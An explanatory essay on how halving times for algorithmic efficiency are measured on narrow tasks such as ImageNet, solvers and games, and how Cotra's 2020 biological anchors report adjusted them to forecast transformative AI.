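# From Halving Times on Narrow AI Tasks to Forecasts for Transformative AI

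## Halving times, effective compute and the task being forecast

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance. Researchers usually state its speed as a halving time, which is how long better algorithms (and, in many estimates, better data) take to halve that computation. Forecasts of when AI might transform the economy depend on this figure. The best known of these forecasts is in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Nobody had built transformative AI when Cotra wrote, so the halving times available to her all came from other tasks.

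### Training computation at a fixed level of performance

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. In his example, a speech-recognition network guesses the words in a recording, receives the right answer and adjusts, millions of times over. Each guess and adjustment takes arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A training run of 10^25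 FLOP is two OOMs larger than GPT-3's.

Better algorithms can raise a system's score or reduce the compute needed to reach an old score. Scores are awkward to compare. As Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points, and a translation score and a chess rating share no unit. They therefore measured the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks only until they matched that figure, and counted the FLOP used. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet,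 and the trend across the seven years gave a halving time of 16 months.

Suppose that in 2020 a developer needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a translation program to some fixed quality, and that the halving time is two years. Reaching the same quality then takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP in 2022, 2 × 10^20 in 2024 and 10^20 in 2026. The 2026 program translates no better than the 2020 one, but training it takes one-eighth of the compute.

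Some sources give a yearly multiplier in place of a halving time. If h is the halving time in years and m the factor by which efficiency improves each year, then

m = 2^(1/h), and in the other direction h = log 2 / log m.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year (m) | OOMs per year (log10 m) | Years for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.26x | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 1.41x | 0.15 | 6.6 |
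| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 7.6 months | 3x | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The relation between halving time and annual progress is far from linear. Lengthening the halving time from two years to three removes only 0.05 OOMs of annual progress, while lengthening it from 3.6 months to 7.6 months removes about ten times as much. Percentages can also mislead. A multiplier of 3x a year is growth of 200%, and economists often quote continuous rates, under which growth of "31%" means a doubling every 2.2 years, or 1.36x annually.

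### Effective compute

Reducing the computation a task needs has the same effect on what a developer can achieve as increasing the computation available. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, if new methods halve the requirement each year, "effective compute" doubles every 12 months. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since a base year. Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy gives an example with 2020 as the base year, in which one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software.

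Hernandez and Brown ask how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Between those years, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the efficiency of training to AlexNet-level performance improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason. The 25-fold gain came from image recognition, but their calculation, one of the earliest of effective compute, applied it to large runs that trained systems to play games and process language.

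A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls the gain "software progress" rather than crediting it to algorithms alone, because much of the measured saving may come from better training data. A forecaster can use the total without knowing how much comes from each, as long as both sources of improvement continue. The post's best guess for the current rate, shown in the last row of the table, is about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x.

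### From a rate to a date

Cotra's method treats computation as the main obstacle to transformative AI. Epoch AI's illustrated summary of her report divides the problem into how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. The computation needed falls as algorithms improve, while the computation a developer can afford rises as developers spend more and hardware delivers more FLOP per dollar. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the amount needed.

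Cotra estimates the requirement by starting from the human brain. She assumes that the brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She then multiplies by an estimate of how much experience the model would need in training. That estimate depends heavily on what she calls the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For the family of hypotheses she weights most, her central estimate of the requirement ranges from about 10^31 FLOP for a short horizon to about 10^38 for a long one.

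The date then follows from a little algebra. Let R be the requirement under base-year methods and C the largest training run that a developer can afford in the base year. Physical computation grows by a factor p each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor m. After t years the budget is C × p^t and the requirement is R / m^t. Setting them equal gives (p × m)^t = R / C, and taking logarithms gives

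t = log10(R / C) / (log10 p + log10 m).

The number of years to arrival equals the gap in OOMs divided by the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, both in OOMs per year.

GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude below an assumed requirement of 10^35 FLOP. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Epoch's data, the gap closes in 15.3 years with a halving time of 16 months and in 18.3 years with a halving time of three years. The difference is only three years because hardware and spending account for most of the growth in effective compute. If physical compute only doubled every two years, the same halving times would give 32 and 48 years. The halving time therefore matters most in forecasts that expect spending or hardware to slow down. With 3.6-fold annual growth and a 16-month halving time, uncertainty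 about the requirement matters more than uncertainty about the halving time, since raising the requirement from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP adds nine years.

The formula assumes constant rates, but forecasters don't expect rates to stay constant. Cotra caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumes that hardware prices eventually level off. Davidson's report estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them, which he guesses requires 4 OOMs more effective compute. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, simple division gives 8 years. A fuller simulation with extra bottlenecks gives about 12, which drops to about 5 when partly capable AI can speed up research and economic growth. When rates vary, the forecaster has to add up each year's progress until the total equals the gap, and the single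 division is only a rough check.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough with the methods of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. If transformative AI needed an idea that no amount of computation could replace, R would be infinite and a halving time could not be applied to it. Even if R is finite, the method gives only the date when training becomes affordable. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra noted that transformative AI could arrive later than that date if suitable data or training environments were lacking, and that a collection of specialised systems could bring it forward.

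### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three alternative ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that drives such a transition, if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages, or if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself drove the change. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

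Cotra made the idea more precise by tying it to economic growth. In her interview with Filan, she described software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of about 25. She forecasts something narrower, a single "transformative model" that would have this effect if many copies of it were at work. Her example is a virtual worker that can do anything a human can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thinks this would be enough to have that effect, but is probably a little more than necessary.

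None of these definitions specifies an ability, so a forecaster has to work out which abilities the effect would require, and the answer changes with the definition. Karnofsky says that a transformative system might lack many human abilities. One that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could qualify without doing any manual work. Qualifying by doing most of the world's jobs is different, because a large share of those jobs involve manual work. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also defines its target by economic effect, but argues that automating purely intellectual work might be enough, because people could do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely from home.

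Two forecasters can agree on every published measurement and still need different halving times, because they are forecasting different tasks. If the transformative task is research, measurements on language and code concern something fairly close to it. If it is most of the work in the economy, the forecaster also needs a rate for physical skill, for which image classifiers and language models provide little direct evidence.

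### A rate from one task, a forecast for another

Call the measured task A and the transformative task B. For A, a researcher can train an old system and a new one to the same score and divide one FLOP count by the other. This comparison is impossible for B because no one has trained a model that can do it. In a passage of the report that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra says that researchers therefore can't directly optimise the compute needed to train such a model, and that it can fall only when improvements they make for proxies, such as image classifiers or language models, happen to help with B too.

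Cotra's full distribution for B's requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, but this uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about the rate. Someone could be right about R and still be wrong about m, because the formula needs m for B and the data only give it for A.

Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and had seen large, widely acknowledged progress. They expected similar rates of progress on other tasks of that kind. For tasks outside it, such as certain kinds of reasoning, they thought the same techniques might bring only small gains, and they left the question open. Under Epoch AI's framework, the rate on any one narrow task should overstate general progress, because some improvements help only with that task, as some ImageNet improvements do.

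On the other hand, the AlexNet figure could be too slow for B. Hernandez and Brown note that a measurement like theirs can start only once some system has reached the threshold, so it misses the earlier period of progress that made the threshold reachable. They suspect that progress is often faster in that period, and B is still entirely in it.

We will not be able to settle the question quickly from experience either, because estimating a rate requires two observations and the first successful training of a transformative model will provide only one.

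## How halving times are measured on single tasks

Cotra's 2020 forecast started from two sets of halving times, one for image recognition and one for older kinds of software such as solvers and chess programs. Both sets depend heavily on which performance level researchers chose and how they compared old methods with new ones.

### Retraining image-recognition networks

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with fifteen later networks, mostly using open-source versions and the settings that came with them. Each network went through the same 1.28 million pictures several times. Working out how to adjust the parameters after a guess takes about twice as much arithmetic as the guess itself, so

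training FLOP = 3 × FLOP per guess × pictures × passes through the set.

AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per prediction and trained for 90 passes through the data, for a training total of 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, uses 0.39 billion per prediction and matched AlexNet's accuracy after 4 passes, or 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. Dividing the first total by the second gives the 44-fold fall. Since log2 of 44 is about 5.5, the compute requirement halved about 5.5 times in 84 months, or once every 15.4 months. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, lists dates and efficiency gains for the record-holding networks. A line fitted to these gives a halving time of 15.8 months, and Hernandez and Brown report 16.

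Only five networks after AlexNet set an efficiency record. GoogLeNet cut the compute requirement 4.3-fold in 2014, and nothing beat it until 2017, when MobileNet and ShuffleNet raised the gain to 11-fold and then 21-fold within three months. The remaining gains came from a second version of ShuffleNet and from EfficientNet.

EfficientNet uses half as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but most of its advantage comes from needing 22 times fewer passes, which makes the result sensitive to details of early training. One such detail is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The usual settings cut it tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. If the 44-fold gain were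 two to four times smaller, the halving time would be 19 to 24 months. AlexNet's own stopping point also matters. After 62 passes it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy, and using that point as the baseline would have given a 30-fold gain and a halving time of about 17 months.

Two other choices made progress look slower than it was. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet that probably had better starting weights than the original, and they did not count the compute that later networks could save with low-precision arithmetic. Counting only the final training run may have had the opposite effect, because the 44-fold figure leaves out the FLOP spent on the automated search that helped find EfficientNet's design.

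Counting FLOP excludes changes in hardware and prices. In DawnBench, a contest to train image classifiers cheaply, entrants cut the cost of matching the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50 from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed to this 184-fold fall. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in about four years.

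### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for a few other tasks from published training figures. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched the English-to-French translation system Seq2Seq three years later with 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. It matched GNMT, a stronger translation system, one year later with 9 times less compute, which gives 4 months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero reached the level of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero a year later with 8 times less compute, also 4 months. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 to the same skill two months later with 5 times less compute, which gives 25 days.

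Each of these rates compares just two systems. A single research group produced both systems in Go and both in Dota, and Hernandez and Brown say that such rates belong to a different regime from those a whole research community achieves over years. The original Dota system also used some of its training compute to adapt to changes made to the game about every two weeks, which the retrained system did not have to do.

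The halving times may be short partly because the periods measured were short. OpenAI describes a pattern in which a new capability takes a lot of compute when it first appears and refined versions then take much less. A comparison that covers only the year after the first system reaches some level captures the time when the easiest savings are still available. These early gains still count toward the long-run average. If efficiency on Go had improved only another threefold over the next five years, the average halving time over all six years would still have been slightly under 16 months.

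### Solvers and textbook algorithms

The longest records come from outside neural networks. Mixed-integer programming is the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Companies have sold programs for it, called solvers, since around 1990, and a researcher can run old and new releases on the same computer. Hernandez and Brown plotted results that Robert Bixby had collected on 1,892 practical problems and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, reports a similar 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015, which is a doubling every 15 months. Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a solver, so he had a reason to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field with greater measured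 progress over that period.

Other comparisons of the same kind of software give much slower rates. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best solvers from each end of that period and estimated that algorithms had become about 50 times faster, a halving time of about 41 months. Hardware became about 20 times faster, making the combined gain about 1,000 times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts the combined gain since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, which places the 2022 estimate at the bottom of its range.

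Part of the gap could be a real slowdown, but the method of comparison can produce a gap almost as large. Koch and colleagues describe a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of the solver CPLEX directly and found an average speed-up of 67.9-fold, or a halving of solving time every 32 months. Bixby tested releases from the same years and published the speed-up from each to the next, and multiplying those gives a halving roughly every year. The time limit likely explains the difference. In Lodi's test the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and when a solver runs out of time, researchers usually record the limit as its time, which understates the speed-up. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers can obtain any speed-up they like by adding problems that old solvers cannot finish and allowing more time.

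*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) covers logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems such as mixed-integer programming, and machine learning. Grace found that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose summary Cotra used, read her results as halving times of 13 to 36 months. Grace does not state that range, but her results imply something close to it. For the slow end, if hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, algorithms that contribute half as much double performance every 36 months. For the fast end, algorithms for mixed-integer programming, her fastest case, doubled in speed about once a year.

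Some of Grace's measurements show slower progress than the slow end of Christiano's range. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For 189 industrial and handcrafted SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, Grace found that the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year, which means it halved in about 39 months. Solving times improved by 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second and by 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds. Her summary of recent competitions gives gains of 5 to 15% a year, which would double performance in roughly 5 to 14 years. SAT solvers did better over a longer period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test in which solvers from 2019, running on hardware from about 1999, solved about as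 many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 hardware.

Several of Grace's domains have no halving time. The record for factoring large numbers grew by 5.5 digits a year, but researchers also used far more computing time for each record, and Grace could not determine how much of the growth came from that. Her machine-learning data measured accuracy rather than the compute needed to reach it.

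*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) has the broadest sample, with 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. Each family is a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement whenever somebody found a method whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. They were responding partly to a 2010 report in which scientific advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors in many areas. That report's evidence came from a single example, linear solvers.

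Just under half of the families barely improved. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because the computation required grew exponentially under the old method but not under the new one. The median family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion. Those rates correspond to halving times of about 12, 5 and 2.8 years.

Progress on a single problem also comes in jumps. For example, the first method for finding the stretch of a number series with the largest sum, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to the cube of the series length. By 1982 researchers had made the number of steps proportional to the length itself, and progress then ended because any method has to read every number. The steady 13-month trend in integer programming is an average over almost two thousand problems of varying difficulty, which Hernandez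 and Brown think partly explains its smoothness. Even averages can flatten, however. In its slides, Gurobi (2017) reports little progress since 2004 in algorithms for linear programming, the simpler version without whole-number restrictions.

### A statistical estimate from ImageNet results

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the ImageNet rate without retraining anything. They collected the published accuracy, training compute, data and date of 124 networks and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from the rest. Accuracy here means the share of pictures for which the network's single best guess is right, a stricter test than the five guesses that Hernandez and Brown allowed. With their central estimates filled in, the equation is

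accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data).

Compute and data are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the compute term by the data term, a shortage of either limits accuracy.

The halving time is how long algorithms take to add as much to C as a doubling of compute does. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, so the halving time is 0.107/0.159 years, or about 8 months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamplings of the data. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

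In annual terms, that interval runs from 1.4x to 10x. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, describes the two estimates as consistent. The interval is wide because most of the 124 networks came from the later years and quite different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well. The equation also assumes a constant pace of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they cannot tell from their data whether this is true.

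Their faster central estimate probably owes more to the choice of networks and the form of the equation than to the two reasons they suggest. They left out retrained copies of older networks, which make up most of Hernandez and Brown's data, and networks found by automated search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet. Their first suggested reason is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes later improvements look small. This can't explain much of the gap, because at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level by their figures, their method gives a halving time of 7.7 months, half of what retraining gave. Their second is that their approach captures better software libraries for running networks on graphics chips. This is not convincing either, because a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations, and their compute figures mostly count operations.

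### Old thresholds and the frontier

The choice of threshold doesn't explain that gap, but it can change a halving time enormously. The data term in the fitted equation caps accuracy. With AlexNet's training set and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is 0.856, so no amount of compute could bring accuracy above about 86%. The right-hand column below gives the compute those methods would have needed, calculated from the equation. The halving times are Erdil and Besiroglu's.

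| Accuracy to match | Halving time (months) | Compute needed with 2012 methods, as a multiple of AlexNet's |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 50 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 100,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 450 million |
| 88% | 0.67 | no amount is enough |

Old methods need almost unlimited compute to reach a target near their performance ceiling, so any new method that gets past that ceiling appears to save an almost unlimited amount. At a low target, an old method can match the new one with moderately more compute, so the new method's advantage looks modest.

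The halving time changes little between targets of 60% and 80%. Most of the tenfold difference appears above 84%, where the table's estimates are also least certain. In this equation, the halving time varies with the target only because the ceiling rises slightly each year, through the coefficient of 0.019 in D. The interval for that coefficient runs from −0.036 to 0.089, which includes zero, and if the true value were zero, every target would have the same halving time.

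The contrast also has a second cause, which does not depend on the equation. Researchers design networks to reach new levels of accuracy, and these networks can use more compute than necessary to reach old levels. After full training, ResNet-50 scored 92.8% on the five-guess test, compared with 88.0% for GoogLeNet. But it needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's 79.1%, so it never appears among the record-holders. Shrinking ResNet-50 to suit this easier target made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching it. A trend measured at AlexNet's level of accuracy therefore misses much of what ResNet-50 contributed.

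Hernandez and Brown checked for this problem by repeating their measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy. To their surprise, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. The check is weak because it compares only two networks. In addition, OpenAI reports a tenfold gain between them, but the compute figures it lists differ by a factor of about 23.

Integer programming shows the same contrast between old and new targets more clearly. Koch and colleagues found 149 problems in a standard collection that no solver from around 2001 could finish within 24 hours. In their account, such a problem almost always first becomes solvable through better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem counts as easy, and any further gains come mostly from hardware. A researcher who times only easy problems would conclude that algorithms had nearly stopped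 improving.

A halving time measured at an old threshold could be much too long for a target beyond the frontier, as transformative AI was when Cotra wrote. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo might easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. But a forecaster can't simply use a frontier halving time such as 0.67 months, which would mean an efficiency gain of more than 200,000-fold every year. A halving time that short reflects a ceiling on what old methods could do, and is little guide to how far the compute needed for a task will fall after someone first achieves it.

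### What the measured tasks have in common

Researchers can measure a halving time only where they agree on a measure of success, such as the share of correct labels, a translation score or the time taken to solve a set of problems. Once they agree on a measure, people can optimise for it. Koch and colleagues warn that developers tuned their solvers heavily on the collections of problems used for testing, which may exaggerate progress. Grace looked for the same effect in the SAT competitions, where some problems are reused from year to year. She thought it was small, because solvers also improved on randomly generated problems that were new each time. She still expected faster progress on well-defined measures than on vaguer qualities that people care about, such as how well speech recognition works in unfamiliar conditions.

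In AI, the effort going into the measured tasks was also growing. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important for sustaining the pace of progress. The field therefore achieved a 16-month halving time while its resources were growing quickly. That rate might not continue if resources stopped growing, and a task that attracted more effort might improve faster.

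Selection bias is another problem, because people tend to measure progress where they have already noticed it. Grace advises treating many of her estimates as optimistic rather than representative, and trusts competitions planned in advance more than examples chosen afterwards. Sherry and Thompson largely avoided this bias by choosing problems that textbook authors considered important, whether or not anyone had improved on the first solution. Their median halving times range from 34 months to 12 years, much longer than the 13 to 16 months of the best-known trends. But textbook problems are an imperfect comparison for AI. Sherry and Thompson included only exact methods, some of which had already reached a mathematical limit, whereas neural networks give approximate answers and nobody knows the least compute needed to train one to a given standard.

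## How the 2020 biological anchors report adjusted the measured rates

Cotra started from the halving times measured on narrower tasks and used her judgement to lengthen them. Her forecast has four main inputs: the compute that a transformative model would have needed in 2020, algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and spending. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she writes that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress and did very little research into it.

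### From 13–36 months to 2–3.5 years

Cotra took two of her starting points from Hernandez and Brown, who found halving times of 16 months for matching AlexNet and 13 months for integer programming. She relied on Christiano's summary of Grace's study of six domains, which gave a range of 13 to 36 months. She chose not to examine the study in detail because Grace wrote it largely before the deep learning boom and because its results are hard to convert into halving times.

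Cotra thought all these figures might overstate progress on a transformative task. They come from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly, whereas researchers could reduce the compute needed for a transformative model only by making progress on proxies. She added that halving this compute might require progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She didn't estimate how much of a gain on image classifiers would carry over to a transformative model, or how many sub-problems there are.

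She then lengthened the halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years. She says there is "massive room for judgment" in this step, expects many readers to change her figures, and accepts that some will think it more reasonable to shorten the measured times.

Because she gives no formula, others have had to guess at the size of the adjustment. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, supposes that the fast end of her range was 14 months before the adjustment and 24 months after it, a factor of about 1.7. However, no single factor turns Christiano's range into hers. Multiplying his 13 to 36 months by 1.7 gives 22 to 61 months, but her slowest figure is 42 months.

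The size of the adjustment therefore depends on the starting point. Her halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16 months for AlexNet, which lowers annual efficiency gains from 1.68x to between 1.22x and 1.41x. She hardly adjusted Christiano's range, since two and three years both fall inside it.

### Six hypotheses with separate rates and ceilings

Cotra's estimate of the 2020 requirement combines six hypotheses. She gave each its own halving time and a limit on how far better algorithms could reduce the requirement. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of her probability among the six and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

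Three of the hypotheses concern a brain-scale neural network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. For these, Cotra calculates

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that convert P into the number of horizons the model must experience in training.

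The three hypotheses differ in the horizon length H, which Astral Codex Ten summarises as seconds, weeks or years. Cotra expects customer service to have a short horizon because much of the training would teach the model to write sensible English, which it can learn almost word by word. The horizon could be years long if a transformative effect depends on abilities that natural selection shaped over multi-year generations.

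Her assumptions for all six hypotheses are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the requirement | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median in 2100 (FLOP) | Halving time | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain performs in a lifetime | 10^28 | 10^26 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of seconds | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
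| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of years | 10^38 | 10^34 | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10^36 | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

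The figures in the short-horizon row are slightly inconsistent. A fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is 33-fold, or 1.5 OOMs rather than 2. Lack of time can't explain the difference, because the requirement under the genome hypothesis has the same halving time and further to fall, yet still falls by the full amount before 2100. Cotra may have rounded 1.5 up to 2 or made an error in the endpoint. The discrepancy is a factor of about three, which shifts a forecast by roughly one year when physical compute grows 3.6-fold annually.

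### Why costlier hypotheses get faster progress

The report assumes shorter halving times and more room for improvement when the training requirement is higher. Cotra's reason, quoted by Hadshar, is that if the requirement is already low, further progress should be difficult and there should be less left to gain. Under the lifetime hypothesis, the methods of 2020 are much closer to the brain's learning efficiency than under the other hypotheses, so researchers have fewer large inefficiencies to remove. Under the evolution hypothesis, training takes as much computation as natural selection used to produce the human brain. Karnofsky considers this assumption very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error.

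The formula suggests another reason to give the long-horizon hypothesis more room. The long-horizon requirement is seven OOMs above the short-horizon one because H is larger, and researchers might find ways to reduce H. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has practised only writing a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that step. Cotra discusses several strategies for shortening horizons, which would help little with tasks whose horizon is already a few seconds. Her ceiling of four OOMs implies that these strategies would succeed only partly, since cutting the horizon from years to seconds would save all seven.

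These arguments support more room for improvement better than they support a faster rate. A large inefficiency may be easy to remove, but it may also have lasted because nobody knows how to remove it. Her figures also look like rounded judgements. The genome and medium-horizon requirements are only one OOM apart and have the same room for improvement, yet the genome requirement halves every three years and the medium-horizon one every two. The evolution requirement is 6.5 OOMs above the medium-horizon one but has the same halving time.

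### What the ceilings do to a forecast

Three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold fall, or about ten halvings. If progress continued at full speed until it reached this limit and then stopped, the medium-horizon requirement would stop falling after 20 years at Cotra's halving time of two years, after 13 years at 16 months, and after just under 7 years at 8 months. The 8-month halving time is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate for ImageNet. With Cotra's halving times, all six requirements would stop falling between 2040 and 2053.

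The table below shows how this affects the forecast date, given as the number of years until a developer can carry out the training run. It uses the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, and assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year with no limit on spending.

| Halving time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 3 OOMs | Ceiling of 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
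| 16 months | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| 8 months | 11.4 | 15.2 | 11.6 |

Shortening the halving time, as Cotra invites readers to do, brings the date forward by at most one year if her ceiling of three OOMs is kept. Even instant progress to the ceiling would do no more, because growth in physical compute must still cover the other 8.5 OOMs. Raising the ceiling to five OOMs as well brings the date forward by almost five years. If physical compute doubled only every two years and the ceiling stayed at three OOMs, every row would give 56 years, regardless of the halving time.

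Hadshar found a similar insensitivity in Cotra's full model. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how far training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030. Their median answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years. Lengthening it by the factor of 1.7, to 2.7 years, did not significantly change the model's output. The ceilings probably explain much of this. At 2.7 years per halving, even the five OOMs of the evolution hypothesis would run out in about 45 years, before the model's median date for transformative AI, which was around 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs for hardware and spending.

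Some ceiling on the total reduction is reasonable, because a requirement that halved every two years would otherwise fall by 12 orders of magnitude in 80 years. The long-horizon requirement would drop from 10^38 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times less than even the lifetime hypothesis's estimate for 2020.

Cotra's ceilings are low compared with the measured records. The 44-fold gain on AlexNet was 1.6 OOMs in seven years, and she allows the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses only two OOMs for the rest of the century. The 780,000-fold speedup in integer programming was 5.9 OOMs in 24 years, more than her highest ceiling. We can't infer the limit for a transformative model from those records, and researchers may have made many of the easiest efficiency gains in neural networks before 2020. Still, two OOMs is a strong assumption, and for anyone who expects fast progress, it affects the forecast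 more than the halving time does.

The forecast also depends on how progress slows near the ceiling, which the halving time and ceiling alone do not determine. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency approaches zero as efficiency nears its limit. The model represents this limit as a probability distribution, with a default range taken from an internal Epoch AI poll.

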